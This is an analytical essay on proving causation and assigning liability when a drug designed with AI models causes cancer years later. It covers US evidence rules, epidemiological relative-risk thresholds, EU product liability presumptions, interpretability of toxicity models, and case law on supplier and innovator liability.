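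Daubert interpreted Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which the judiciary amended in 2023. The amended rule requires the party offering an expert to show that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that this standard already existed, but many courts had treated its requirements as matters for the jury to weigh, so the amendment put the standard into the text. A claimant must therefore persuade a judge that the science is sound before presenting it to a jury.

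Floyd Ruffin's case failed when the judge screened his expert evidence. He cleaned oil from the Louisiana shore for five months after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, and five years later doctors diagnosed him with prostate cancer. His expert, the epidemiologist Benjamin Rybicki, attributed the cancer to polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons (PAHs), a family of more than 200 chemicals that occur in crude oil. The trial judge excluded his testimony, partly because Rybicki had not identified the dose that causes the disease.

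In 2025 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the exclusion but refused to require an exact dose. Faegre Drinker's *Significant Drug & Device Developments of 2025* (2025), a law firm's review for manufacturers, called this a departure from the traditional approach and expected it to spread. In May 2026 the court withdrew its opinion and issued a new one, which still does not require an exact dose. An expert must show that the chemical can cause the disease at levels a human could realistically have encountered.

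Ruffin still lost. Rybicki had accepted that benzo(a)pyrene was "probably the only" PAH that causes cancer, and neither he nor Ruffin claimed that Ruffin had been exposed to that chemical specifically. The studies of benzo(a)pyrene also concerned cancer in general or tumours in animals, while Rybicki's human evidence on prostate cancer concerned PAHs as a group. Elrod held that the evidence must link the chemical in question to the claimant's type of cancer.

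The patient in the invented case could prove exposure more easily, because pharmacy records could show the drug and the dose. Someone who breathed dust from an AI-designed material at work would have the same problem as Ruffin. Both would also face a stricter test than a person exposed to a known poison. Chief Judge Pryor (2024), writing for another federal appeals court, explained that two other clean-up workers had to prove general causation because crude oil and the dispersants used on it are not known toxins. Few courts would regard a newly invented molecule as a known toxin either.

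Judges can get help with the science from the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, 2025), which does not bind them. Its editors had all the older guides revised or rewritten and added new ones on computer science and AI. Much of the epidemiology chapter carries over from the 2011 edition, according to Schachtman Law's *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease*, a blog post by a lawyer who considers two of the chapter's authors friendly to claimants. Elsewhere Schachtman Law complains that the chapter offers no better way to keep out witnesses with little training in epidemiology.

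### Whether it caused this patient's cancer

The usual way to prove specific causation is differential etiology, in which an expert lists the possible causes of the illness and rules them out until one remains or is clearly the most likely. Matthew Williams, another clean-up worker, lost at this step. He was diagnosed with chronic sinus inflammation ten years after the spill. In *Williams v. BP Exploration & Production*, Judge Higginbotham (2025) noted that by some estimates 5% to 12% of the population have the condition.

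One of Williams's experts named six theories of what causes the disease and dismissed them all in one sentence because Williams had been healthy before the spill, without discussing Williams's later jobs or home. The other expert had apparently reused a report written for a different client, whose name appeared in it six times. This expert also mistakenly doubled the true benzene levels, yet still calculated a risk 100 times lower than the US environmental regulator considers acceptable. The court upheld the exclusion of both experts.

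A careful expert would still struggle with a common cancer, because many cases have no known cause and nobody can rule out a cause that they can't identify. Courts then often turn back to the statistics. Let the rate of the disease be r among people who did not take the drug, so that the rate among users is RR × r, where RR is the relative risk. Of the users' cases, r would have occurred anyway and the remaining (RR − 1) × r are extra. The share of extra cases is therefore:

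(RR − 1) / RR

Among a drug's users, the share of disease cases attributable to the drug is (RR − 1) / RR, where RR is the relative risk. For a typical user with the disease, this share is the probability that the drug caused it. A civil claimant has to show a probability above 50%, and this share exceeds 50% only when the relative risk exceeds 2.

When the Supreme Court sent Daubert back to the lower court, the appeals judges required evidence that Bendectin had more than doubled the risk. The Texas Supreme Court took a similar approach in another Bendectin case, Merrell Dow v. Havner (1997). Faegre Drinker's *Foundation, Not Façade* (2025) explains that claimants in Texas must have either direct scientific proof of general causation or indirect evidence from epidemiology. In England, women who had suffered blood clots after taking contraceptive pills lost XYZ v Schering (2002) because the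 judge put the relative risk at about 1.7, which means a 41% probability that the pills caused a given woman's clot.

Other courts treat a relative risk of 2 as a guide. In Landrigan v. Celotex (1992), the widow of an asbestos worker with colon cancer relied on a relative risk of 1.55 and on her husband's lack of other risk factors. The New Jersey Supreme Court refused to reject such evidence merely because the relative risk was below 2.

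Arithmetic supports the New Jersey view in some cases. At a relative risk of 1.6, the drug adds 0.6 cases for every 1.0 from other causes, so the probability that it caused a given patient's disease is 37.5%. If tests on the patient rule out the causes of half of those other cases, the comparison becomes 0.6 to 0.5, and the probability rises to about 55%. But this works only if the drug adds the same risk for everyone. If it multiplies each person's existing risk, ruling out other causes shrinks both figures in the same proportion and the probability stays at 37.5%.

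### A worked example

Suppose researchers follow 5,000 users of the drug for ten years, looking for a cancer that normally strikes 10 people per 100,000 each year. That makes 50,000 person-years, in which they would expect five cases if the drug were harmless. Counts of rare, independent events follow a Poisson distribution, so the chance of seeing k cases is e^(−5) × 5^k / k!. Adding up the chances for the observed number of cases and every higher number gives the one-sided p-value, the chance of seeing at least that many cases if the drug were harmless.

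| Cases among the users | Relative risk | One-sided p-value | Probability that the drug caused a given case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.56 | 0% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.13 | 37.5% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.03 | 50% |
| 11 | 2.2 | 0.014 | 54.5% |
| 15 | 3.0 | 0.0002 | 66.7% |

With eight cases the claim fails because chance could easily explain the excess and the probability of causation is well under half. With ten, the result passes the conventional 0.05 test, but the probability is exactly 50%, which is not "more likely than not". An eleventh case would raise it above 50% for every patient. The estimate is also very uncertain. For ten cases, the 95% confidence interval for the relative risk runs from just under 1 to about 3.7, so the true probability could be anything from zero to 73%.

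### When a drug brings a disease forward

The formula assumes that the drug played no part in the five expected patients' disease. Epidemiologists, notably Sander Greenland and James Robins, have objected since the late 1980s that this need not be true, because a drug might make a cancer appear sooner in people who would have developed it anyway.

Suppose the drug makes the disease develop 1.6 times as fast, so that a cancer due in year 8 appears in year 5 and one due in year 16 appears in year 10. Eight cases that would have appeared over 16 years, one every two years, now all appear within ten. At year 10, the researchers count eight cases where they expected five. They find a relative risk of 1.6 and calculate a 37.5% probability that the drug caused any given case, although it harmed all eight patients.

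Defenders of the threshold reply that the claimant has the burden of proof and so must produce biological evidence that the drug speeds up the disease. The case counts cannot provide that evidence, because the total would be the same if the drug had caused three new cancers and not affected the other five patients. Defenders can also argue that a drug that brings a cancer forward by three years has done three years' worth of harm, so damages should be lower.

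Both points are fair, but they concern who should bear the uncertainty and how much compensation to pay, not whether 37.5% is the right probability. If the study is sound and the drug protects nobody from the cancer, 37.5% is a minimum, and a court that treats it as the best estimate errs in the manufacturer's favour.

The threshold is also crude because it treats everyone in a group alike. At a relative risk of 1.9, nobody recovers, although the drug caused at least 47% of the cases, whereas at 2.1 everyone can recover, although up to 48% would have had the disease anyway. A compensation scheme for British nuclear workers avoids this by making payments that rise in steps once the probability that radiation caused a cancer reaches 20%. A worker whose probability is 37.5% receives half of the full amount.

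### Products that reach few people

With ten times as many users, the researchers would expect 50 cases. If they found 80, the relative risk would again be 1.6. If the drug were harmless, they would find that many in fewer than one in 10,000 such studies, so general causation would be fairly secure. The probability that the drug caused a given patient's disease would still be 37.5%, because the relative risk would be the same.

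General causation is therefore harder to establish for small products than for blockbusters. If AI makes it cheap to design a drug for a few thousand patients, or a chemical for a handful of factories, there may never be enough users to establish it. If the drug with 5,000 users really raised the risk 1.6 times, the ten-year study would have only a 28% chance of finding ten or more cases. A case-control study would be very unlikely to help, because 5,000 users in a country of 60 million are one person in 12,000, and a study of 1,000 cancer patients would probably not include any of them.

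Studying many small products also produces many false alarms. If researchers studied 100 harmless drugs in this way, about three would show ten or more cases of the cancer by chance. Researchers would look for dozens of diseases, which would add more false alarms, so a judge would have good reason to distrust a single positive result.

Scientists could study the users of several similar molecules together. That may be good science if the molecules act on the body in the same way, but it carries a legal risk, as Ruffin shows, because a claimant would have to explain why a result for the molecules as a group applies to the one the patient took.

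These difficulties largely disappear for a signature disease, one that rarely occurs without a particular exposure. The standard example is mesothelioma, which affects perhaps one or two people per million each year without asbestos exposure. If the 5,000 users developed a disease with a background rate of one per million per year, researchers would expect 0.05 cases in ten years. Three cases would mean a relative risk of 60 and a 98% probability that the drug caused any given case. If the drug were harmless, that many cases would occur by chance in only about one in 50,000 studies.

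Some products leave a mark in the individual patient, as Skysona did with its inserted DNA. Aristolochic acid, a poison in some herbal remedies, leaves a distinctive pattern of mutations in tumours of the urinary tract. This evidence does not depend on the number of users, so a stored tumour sample could help a claimant more than another study. But most drugs have no known mark, and scientists would have to discover a new drug's mark before anyone could look for it.

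### How EU law eases the proof

The EU's highest court considered a disease of uncertain cause in W v. Sanofi Pasteur (2017). W, a Frenchman, received three doses of a hepatitis B vaccine between December 1998 and July 1999. His symptoms began in August 1999, and doctors later diagnosed multiple sclerosis. Scientists had not established that the vaccine could cause the disease. To argue that it had, W and later his family relied on the short interval between vaccination and symptoms, his previous good health, his lack of a family history of the disease, and reports of similar cases.

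The Court of Justice held that a national judge may find a defect and a causal link from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even if medical research neither confirms nor excludes the link. It also held that national law may not treat a fixed list of facts as automatic proof, because that would shift the burden of proof that the directive places on the claimant. W's family still lost in the French courts.

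US commentators often contrast the case with Daubert, since a French judge could in principle find causation where a US judge would not let the jury hear the expert. The ruling is less useful to people who fall ill late, because W's strongest evidence was that the symptoms began within weeks. The patient in the invented case fell ill after 16 years, and over that time most people change jobs, take other medicines and grow old enough for cancer to be common.

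The European Union's 2024 product liability directive requires the claimant to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link, but Article 10 adds presumptions that the defendant can rebut. Under Article 10(3), the court presumes the causal link if the claimant establishes that the product is defective and the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect".

This could matter greatly for the drug with 50,000 users and a relative risk of 1.6. A court could find the drug defective because patients were not warned of its cancer risk. The patient has that cancer, so the court would presume causation. The manufacturer would answer that 62.5% of such cancers among users would have happened without the drug. If that figure alone rebuts the presumption, Article 10(3) gives little help to anyone whose relative risk is below 2. If it does not, a European patient can win on evidence that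 would lose in Texas. No court has ruled on this.

Under Article 10(4), if a claimant faces "excessive difficulties" because of technical or scientific complexity and shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, give examples of this complexity, including the link between a medicine and a health condition and links that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The patient would probably meet the "excessive difficulties" condition.

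The second is harder, because the directive does not define "likely". It must mean less than the ordinary standard of proof, or the presumption would help nobody. With eight cases against an expected five, one court might accept the excess as enough, while another might object that chance alone would produce an excess that large in about one in seven or eight studies. National courts will probably differ until the Court of Justice rules.

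The presumption applies only after the parties have disclosed the evidence they hold. If a defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, a different rule lets the court presume that the product was defective, but not that the defect caused the disease.

### Evidence produced by AI

By 2050, AI models may do much of this work, such as searching health records for unexpected cancers or estimating which mutations a molecule causes. If a US expert relies on a model, Rule 702 already requires the expert to show that the model is reliable. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin thinks US evidence rules are mostly adequate but sees a gap when a non-expert simply reports an AI system's conclusion (summary reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

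Federal judges drafted Rule 707 to close that gap. It would apply Rule 702's standards to AI output that a party offers without an expert. After public comment, the advisory committee decided in May 2026 not to advance it. Furman reports that a revised draft would ordinarily still require an expert, with exceptions for other convincing proof, and that there is a plan to consult technical specialists in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Since then, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials have moved closer to shelving the project.

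The stalled rule would change little in a late-harm claim, because proving causation takes an expert anyway. Its draft commentary is more useful as a source of questions a judge could ask under Rule 702: whether the training data represent the people in the case, whether anyone has validated the model in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators had access to it, what records it keeps and whether someone can reproduce its output. If nobody can explain how the model reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the output unless validation studies show a low error rate.

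Some of these questions will be hard to answer if the developer retired the model decades earlier. Suppose the patient's lawyers discover that in 2027 a toxicity model flagged the drug as a possible carcinogen, and they want to use the prediction as evidence of general causation. The design company used the model to screen candidates, and a screening tool can be useful even if most of its flags are wrong.

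If 5% of candidates cause cancer, and the model flags 80% of those and 10% of the harmless ones, then out of 1,000 candidates it flags 40 dangerous molecules and 95 harmless ones. A flagged molecule therefore has about a 30% chance of being dangerous. The prediction supports the claim but doesn't prove it, and the 30% can be calculated only if someone measured the model's error rates and kept the results. The same prediction may be much stronger evidence about whether the people who chose the molecule were careless.

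## Tracing a harmful design to a model's output or a person's choice

If the patient has shown that the drug caused the cancer, a strict liability claim against the manufacturer would not require the patient to explain how the defect got into the molecule. Other claims depend on that explanation. In California, a patient who challenges a prescription drug's design has to prove negligence, a rule the California Supreme Court restated in *Gilead Tenofovir Cases* (2026). A claim against the design company or the model developer would also depend on what happened in 2027.

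### Five ways a dangerous molecule can get through

| What went wrong | Example from 2027 | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction | The toxicity model gave the drug a low cancer risk | The stored score, and the same result when someone reruns that version of the model |
| Overridden warning | The model flagged the drug and the team went ahead | The flag, and a note or meeting record of who saw it and why they continued |
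| Missing objective | The team asked for strong binding and easy manufacture, and never asked about cancer | The instructions and settings, with no measure of cancer risk among them |
| Misread output | The team took a score to mean something it did not measure | The model's documentation, compared with how the team's reports describe the score |
| Skipped test | The company cancelled an animal study because the prediction looked good | A test plan that includes the study, and a later plan that relies on the prediction |

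Gaps in the design file can make it unclear what the model reported and what people did with it. If no cancer-risk score survives, the team may never have asked for one, or someone may have failed to save it. If a warning has no comment beside it, a scientist may have considered it and gone ahead, or nobody may have read it.

Even complete records can leave it unclear whether the model or its users made the mistake. *What Molecular Structure Cannot Tell Us* (2026) describes a model trained on Tox21, a public collection of laboratory results for thousands of chemicals. Aspirin was not in its training data, and the model rated the drug negative on all 12 of the collection's tests. It gave aspirin a score of only 0.069 for disrupting mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, although this effect is well established for aspirin-type compounds.

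The paper traces this failure, which looks like a wrong prediction, to the design of the laboratory tests and to confounded data. A model can correctly predict the result of a test that misses the effect. A team that took the model's score to mean "safe for mitochondria" would then have misread an accurate output.

A model's error and a person's mistake can also combine. If a wrong prediction led a company to cancel an animal study, the model's developer and the people who cancelled the study could each blame the other.

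### Sleipner A: a design error that investigators traced

Engineers have traced a disaster to a computer analysis before. On 23 August 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a North Sea gas platform, sprang a leak during a submersion test in a Norwegian fjord and sank within 18 minutes. All 22 people on board escaped. Wackers (2004) recounts in *Resonating Cultures* that the base broke up on the way down, so investigators had no wreck to examine. They did have the design details, the computer results and the accounts of people who had heard the wall fail.

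The designers had used finite element analysis, in which a computer divides a structure into small pieces, in this case 23,000, and calculates the forces on each. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991), the platform's operator, Statoil, found two months after the sinking that the analysis had calculated the shear forces in the failed walls at only 53% of their true value. Shear forces push one part of a wall sideways past the next. Statoil also found that the steel reinforcement was badly arranged. Its team had considered 24 other possible causes.

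Several groups then checked this explanation. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF recalculated the forces for Statoil with different software, and full-scale tests in Sweden confirmed its results. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) describes a separate analysis at the University of Toronto, which predicted that the wall would fail under 62 metres of water. The real wall had failed at about 65 metres, while the design rules of the time gave a failure depth of 120 metres.

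The engineers also relied on the software to identify the critical places to check by hand, and because its figures were wrong, it never picked out the ends of these walls. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997), a SINTEF conference paper, called for commercial programs to warn users automatically when errors were likely.

The investigators succeeded partly because the base failed less than three years after the main calculations, while the files and the engineers were still available. They could also reproduce the failure by recalculating the forces or by building a section of wall and loading it until it cracked. In the invented case, 22 years separate the design from the diagnosis. Nobody can reproduce the patient's cancer, and biologists have no equations for cancer as reliable as those engineers have for concrete.

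People disagreed about blame despite all this evidence. Wackers argues that there was no error, because the design had passed its quality checks and looked sound to the people working on it, and that investigators who start from a disaster find mistakes nobody could easily have seen beforehand. Wackers also says that lawyers focused the claim on the main contractor, which influenced the early conclusions, and that SINTEF's reports stayed closed until the parties settled. The contractor and its owner paid 385 million kroner in all without admitting liability, according to Lindberg's *Sleipner A GBS*, so no court ruled.

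It is hard to accept that a calculation wrong by almost half contained no error. But the point about hindsight matters in a negligence claim, because it was much easier for the investigators to prove that the output was wrong than that the engineers should have noticed.

### Explaining a toxicity prediction years later

A toxicity model is harder to examine than a finite element program because it learns its rules from data and nobody writes them down. If someone has kept the model, an investigator can rerun it to confirm what it predicted. Finding out why it made that prediction is much harder, and research on this from 2025 and 2026 has had mixed results.

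A common method highlights the parts of a molecule that influenced a model's prediction, then removes them to see whether the prediction changes. In *BiScale-GTR* (2026), removing the highlighted fragments made the predictions much worse, and some of the fragments matched chemical groups that toxicologists already link to mutations. In a lawsuit, an explanation like this might show that the dangerous part of the drug had no influence on the model's prediction.

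Explaining why a model predicted toxicity does not show how a chemical causes disease. *ToxLens* (2026) tested its explanations on only 10 molecules for each kind of toxicity, and presents them as a way to diagnose the model, not as evidence of how the chemicals do harm. For aspirin, the explanation of the mitochondrial score pointed mainly to the molecule's ring, although its acid group causes the effect. An expert witness would have to say whether the model had failed to learn the real mechanism or the explanation had misrepresented the model.

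Removing atoms can also mislead, because it creates molecules unlike any in the training data. *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis* (2025) avoids this with a model that adds up a separate contribution from each fragment, so researchers can remove one fragment's contribution without changing the molecule. But developers must build the model this way from the start, so an investigator in 2050 could not add the feature to a model from 2027.

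*Evaluating machine learning models for predicting pesticide toxicity to honey bees* (2025) looks for the smallest change to a molecule that would reverse the model's prediction. The method works with any model. It could show how close the model came to flagging a drug, but not how the team would have responded to a flag.

*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) works through invented cases involving cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education. It finds that an expert would struggle to prove fault or a defect even if the defendant handed over its documents, training data and logs. Harm from a drug is easier to trace in one respect, because the prediction about a molecule was a single output that somebody could have saved, whereas a robot's software keeps making decisions until the accident and may keep learning.

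### Would the team have chosen something safer?

If the model wrongly predicted a low cancer risk for the drug, the claimant still has to show that the error made a difference. The usual test in negligence is whether the harm would have happened but for the careless act. If the molecule came from a model, the drug would not exist without it, but that proves only that the model was involved. It is more useful to ask whether the team would have chosen a safer candidate without the model, or with a correct prediction from it.

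Whether the model's output led to the harmful design depends on what else the team was considering in 2027. If the chemists had ranked this molecule first before they ran the model, they would probably have chosen it anyway. A correct warning might still have changed their minds, and the best evidence for this is how they treated other warnings. If the model flagged 50 other candidates as cancer risks and the team dropped 45 of them, there is roughly a 90% chance that it would have dropped this one too. If the team dropped only five, a correct warning would probably not have changed its decision.

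The replacement also has to be safer. Candidates from the same search often resemble each other. If the next one on the list had a 50% chance of carrying the same hazard, the chance that a correct warning would have spared the patient would be 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, which is too low for a civil claim. If the next candidate was chemically unrelated, and 5% of candidates cause cancer, the chance would be 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%. Nobody in 2050 could tell these cases apart without the list of candidates and a record of what the team did with them.

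The Sleipner engineers could test alternative designs directly. Collins and colleagues ran 14 analyses and found that the wall could have resisted about 20 metres more water if the steel ties lower down had continued further up, or if certain bars had been about half a metre longer. Either change should have got the base through its test, in which the wall had to resist about 70 metres of water. Correct computer results alone might not have saved it. Statoil's team concluded that the joint would still not have been properly designed, because it needed a detailed analysis of its own.

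### Rejected candidates as evidence of a defect

A safer alternative can also help prove that the product was defective. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges, publishes summaries of the law that US courts often follow. Under section 2(b) of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative could have reduced or avoided the product's foreseeable risks, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe.

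Claimants often have to pay an expert to work out such an alternative, and Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that a victim may be unable to do this with AI systems. A design company's list of rejected candidates could already contain one. If candidate 17 bound the target almost as well and had a better toxicity score, the company would struggle to argue that nobody had thought of it. An expert could make candidate 17 in 2050 from its stored structure and test it on cells and animals. These tests would not prove it safe in people over 16 years, because nobody would have taken it.

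Manufacturers have stronger defenses when the product is a medicine. Under section 6(c) of the same Restatement, a prescription drug's design is defective only if no properly informed doctor would prescribe it to any group of patients, so the existence of a better alternative counts for less. Some courts have treated a different molecule as a different product rather than an alternative design. Others have held that federal drug law blocks some design claims, because a company cannot change an approved drug without the FDA's permission. The list is therefore likely to be most useful in claims about industrial chemicals and materials.

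### The Gilead case

In August 2026 California's highest court ruled on what a drug company owes patients when it has a possibly safer drug in development. Gilead makes two forms of the HIV drug tenofovir, TDF and TAF. It began selling TDF in 2001 and then compared the two in a 14-day trial with 30 people. It stopped developing TAF in 2004, resumed in 2010 and won approval in 2015.

Patients who had taken TDF and suffered kidney, bone or tooth damage sued Gilead for negligence. They alleged that Gilead knew TAF was safer and, to protect its sales, held it back until the patent on TDF was about to expire. Gilead replied that the early trial had not shown TAF to be better. The patients did not claim that TDF was defective.

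An appeal court let the claim proceed in 2024, but the California Supreme Court reversed that decision on 3 August 2026 and ordered judgment for Gilead. The law firm GMSR lists the reversal in its record of the appeal, *Gilead Tenofovir Cases*. Five justices joined the main opinion, which held that a manufacturer owes no duty of care to users of a non-defective drug when it decides whether and when to sell a supposedly safer one.

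The majority reasoned that a company cannot know from early trials that one drug is safer than another. It also feared that juries would judge old research decisions with hindsight, and that companies would stop studying backup drugs if the results could be used against them. Justice Evans dissented and would have let a jury decide what Gilead knew.

A computer prediction is much weaker evidence than a trial in 30 people, so a patient in California could not win just by showing that a model had ranked a rejected candidate as safer. But the court left room for negligent-design claims, in which the patient argues that the drug on sale was defective because a better design was available. Gibson Dunn, a law firm that represented industry groups on Gilead's side, accepts in *California Supreme Court Rejects a "Duty to Innovate" for Drug Manufacturers* that evidence about a newer compound can still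 matter if the patient ties it to such a defect, and that a company's ordinary records of why it made its choices remain relevant. In parallel federal cases with more than 3,000 plaintiffs, patients did allege a design defect over the same two drugs, according to a court order on Justia.

The EU takes a similar approach. Under Article 7(3) of its new directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one is already on the market or arrives later. A better candidate that never reached the market could hardly make the product defective either.

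### Could anyone have discovered the danger?

Under the EU directive, a manufacturer can also avoid liability through the development-risk defence in Article 11(1)(e). It must prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered when the product went on the market, or while the manufacturer still controlled it. The manufacturer's own lack of knowledge is not enough. In Commission v United Kingdom (1997), which concerned the same defence in the 1985 directive, the Court of Justice held that the most advanced knowledge counts, as long as it was accessible at the time.

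The defence is not available in every country, so two patients harmed by the same pill could get different results. Under Article 18, a country can keep existing rules that exclude the defence if it notifies the European Commission by 9 December 2026. Under the old directive, Finland and Luxembourg excluded it altogether, and Spain excluded it for medicines and food. Countries can also introduce new exclusions for specific kinds of product if these are proportionate and serve the public interest.

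It is unsettled whether a hazard counts as discoverable because an available AI model could have predicted it. The patient would argue that a model anyone could use in 2033 was part of that year's technical knowledge. The manufacturer would reply that a prediction is only a suspicion, since about 70% of flagged molecules are harmless at the error rates in the earlier example.

A sensible court would probably ask what following up the flag would have revealed. If a study feasible in 2033 would have confirmed the danger, the defect was discoverable, and the flag gave a careful firm a reason to run that study. If no such study was feasible, the flag alone would hardly make the defect discoverable. But a manufacturer that had seen the flag would be in a weaker position in England. In A v National Blood Authority (2001), people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions won even though nobody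 could have identified the infected bags, because the judge held that the defence does not protect a producer against a known risk.

A rival company's confidential model would probably not count, since nobody else could use it. The directive's test is the state of knowledge when the product reached the market, so the patient could rely on models released up to 2033, and a company that screened the molecule only once, in 2027, would be exposed to liability. The patient could not fairly rely on a model from 2050, which might flag the drug only because its training data included data on the people the drug had harmed.

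### One warning among thousands

Even if the model did warn of the harm, the warning doesn't prove that the team was careless, because it may have been one line in a very large file. A team that checks 201 candidates for 50 kinds of harm receives about 10,000 predictions. If the model wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases, about 1,000 of those predictions will be false alarms, including about five for the chosen molecule. If the errors are independent, a harmless molecule has only a 0.5% chance (0.9^50) of avoiding every flag.

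Low scores are also hard to interpret without knowing how common the harm is among candidates. A 3% chance of causing cancer is below average if 5% of candidates cause cancer, but thirty times the average if only 0.1% do.

US courts sometimes judge care by a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in a 1947 barge case. A firm is careless if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose the 3% figure is right, and the drug, if dangerous, would cause 30 extra cancers among 50,000 users. At $1 million per cancer, the expected harm is 3% of $30 million, or $900,000. A laboratory test that catches half of all dangerous molecules would prevent $450,000 of that harm, so by this formula the company would be careless to skip a $20,000 test.

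Following up all 1,000 false alarms would cost $20 million, nearly all of it spent on molecules that nobody was going to sell. Following up the few about the chosen molecule would cost about $100,000. The number of warnings is therefore a good reason to ignore most of them, but not those about the drug that the company went on to sell.

Hindsight can still distort how a jury sees the evidence. A lawyer who knows in 2050 which cancer the patient has can search the file for a line that mentions it, and a jury shown only that line may wonder how anyone missed it. The company would need the rest of the file to show how many harmless drugs had received equally strong warnings, and the patient would need it to show that the company had investigated other warnings like this one.

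## Which firms in the design chain can be held liable

The patient in the invented case could sue the manufacturer, the design company that chose the molecule, the model developer, or all three. Each claim has different requirements, and the claim against the manufacturer is the easiest.

### The manufacturer

The patient can identify the manufacturer from the name on the box. Under the European Union's 2024 directive, a firm counts as a manufacturer if it makes a product, has someone else design or make it, or puts its own name on it. A drug company therefore can't avoid liability by showing that it bought the molecule from a design company. Under Article 13, it also can't reduce what it owes the patient by pointing to someone else's mistake, though it can later try to recover money from other liable firms.

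If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative is liable too. If the patient can't identify any of these firms, a distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of the patient's request. This could matter for an unbranded chemical or material, because its distributor would have to identify in 2050 the firm that supplied it in 2033.

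In the United States, drug claims usually concern the warning, and the manufacturer of a brand-name drug must update its label as soon as reasonable evidence links the drug to a serious hazard, even without proof that the drug is the cause. After a study in 2040, the manufacturer could have to add a cancer warning, but it would come too late for someone who took the drug only in 2033.

After the drug's patent expires, most patients will get generic copies, which fill about 94% of US prescriptions for drugs that have a generic version. Generic makers must copy the brand-name label, and in PLIVA v. Mensing (2011) the US Supreme Court held that federal law therefore blocks claims that their warnings were inadequate. A patient harmed by a generic may need to sue a firm that did not make the pill they took.

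### The firm that created the drug

In *T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corporation* (2017), the California Supreme Court allowed a claim against a company that had sold its rights to a drug years before the alleged injury. Novartis had marketed the asthma drug Brethine, which doctors also prescribed to delay premature labour without FDA approval for that use. It sold the rights in December 2001. In 2007 a woman pregnant with twins took generic versions from two other manufacturers, and doctors later diagnosed both children with autism. The twins alleged that Novartis should have warned of a risk to the fetal brain, which rat studies had suggested since 1985.

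The court held that the twins could sue, without deciding whether the drug had harmed them. Only the brand-name company could strengthen the warning by itself, so it knew that any gap in its label would also appear on every generic's label. A duty to patients who took generics would not add to its work, because federal law already required it to keep the label accurate.

The justices agreed unanimously that a brand-name company owes this duty while it owns the drug, but split 4–3 on whether it can remain liable after selling the rights, according to Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *California Supreme Court Recognizes “Innovator Liability”*. FDLI's *T.H. v. Novartis Pharmaceuticals Corp* (2018) notes that nearly every other court to consider such claims had rejected them.

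T.H. only weakly supports a claim against a design company that never controlled the label. The patient could argue that the company determined something just as important, the molecule that every later manufacturer had to copy. But the same court had rejected a more distant claim in O'Neil v. Crane (2012), where a sailor's family sued the makers of a warship's valves and pumps over asbestos in replacement parts from other suppliers. The sailor first worked near the equipment more than 20 years after its installation and fell ill about 40 years after that. The court called the connection "extremely remote".

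In its 2026 Gilead ruling, the California Supreme Court was also reluctant to impose a duty where the harm depended on uncertain research and on decisions outside the company's control. A design company could make the same argument about the six years of trials, the regulator's review and the manufacturer's decision to sell.

The patient would have a better claim if the design company had passed on misleading safety information. US courts can hold someone liable for carelessly giving false information that leads to physical harm, even if the victim never saw it. The California Supreme Court applied this rule to a school district that wrote a misleading reference for a former employee, who then molested a student at the next school. A design company that left the model's cancer warning out of the file it gave the manufacturer would be in a similar position. If the file included the warning,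 the manufacturer would have to explain why it went ahead.

### Teflon in jaw implants

The model developer is even further from the patient. A general-purpose AI model has thousands of uses, and US courts have usually protected suppliers of multi-purpose materials and parts from liability. The leading example is the Eighth Circuit's *In re Temporomandibular Joint (TMJ) Implants Products Liability Litigation* (1996).

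Vitek made jaw implants from DuPont's Teflon, including a thin film meant to protect against wear. The film broke into particles inside patients' jaws, and in 1991 the FDA ordered the implants off the market. Vitek went bankrupt, so about 280 cases proceeded against DuPont and a distributor.

DuPont had known about the medical use for decades. In 1967 it told the hospital where Homsy worked that it had not done the long-term studies needed for medical use and that published reports described Teflon implants disintegrating in load-bearing joints. The hospital signed a disclaimer, and Homsy replied that later research had solved the problem.

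The appeals court ruled for DuPont. It reasoned that the film was safe for many purposes, so the defect lay in Vitek's decision to put it in a jaw. The court held that foreseeing this use did not make DuPont liable, because suppliers would otherwise need an expert in every customer's business. Each implant sold for at least $50 and contained a few cents' worth of DuPont's material. The court noted exceptions for suppliers that design a part specially for a particular use and for those that have some control over the design of the final product.

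Judge Heaney dissented in *Temporomandibular Joint (TMJ) Implant Recipients v. E.I. Du Pont De Nemours*. He would have let a jury decide what DuPont knew and whether it should have refused to sell Teflon for implants or given Vitek better warnings.

DuPont stopped selling to Vitek in 1989 because of the lawsuits. The House Judiciary Committee's *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* (1998) found that courts had very rarely held suppliers of implant materials liable, but that some had stopped supplying them anyway, partly because of the cost of litigation. The act, which Congress passed that year, lets suppliers leave a case early unless they also made or sold the implant, or their material failed to meet the contract or certain specifications, including ones they had published. It also allows a court to bring a negligent supplier back after a judgment. The act covers only implants, so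 an AI developer could not use it in a case about a drug.

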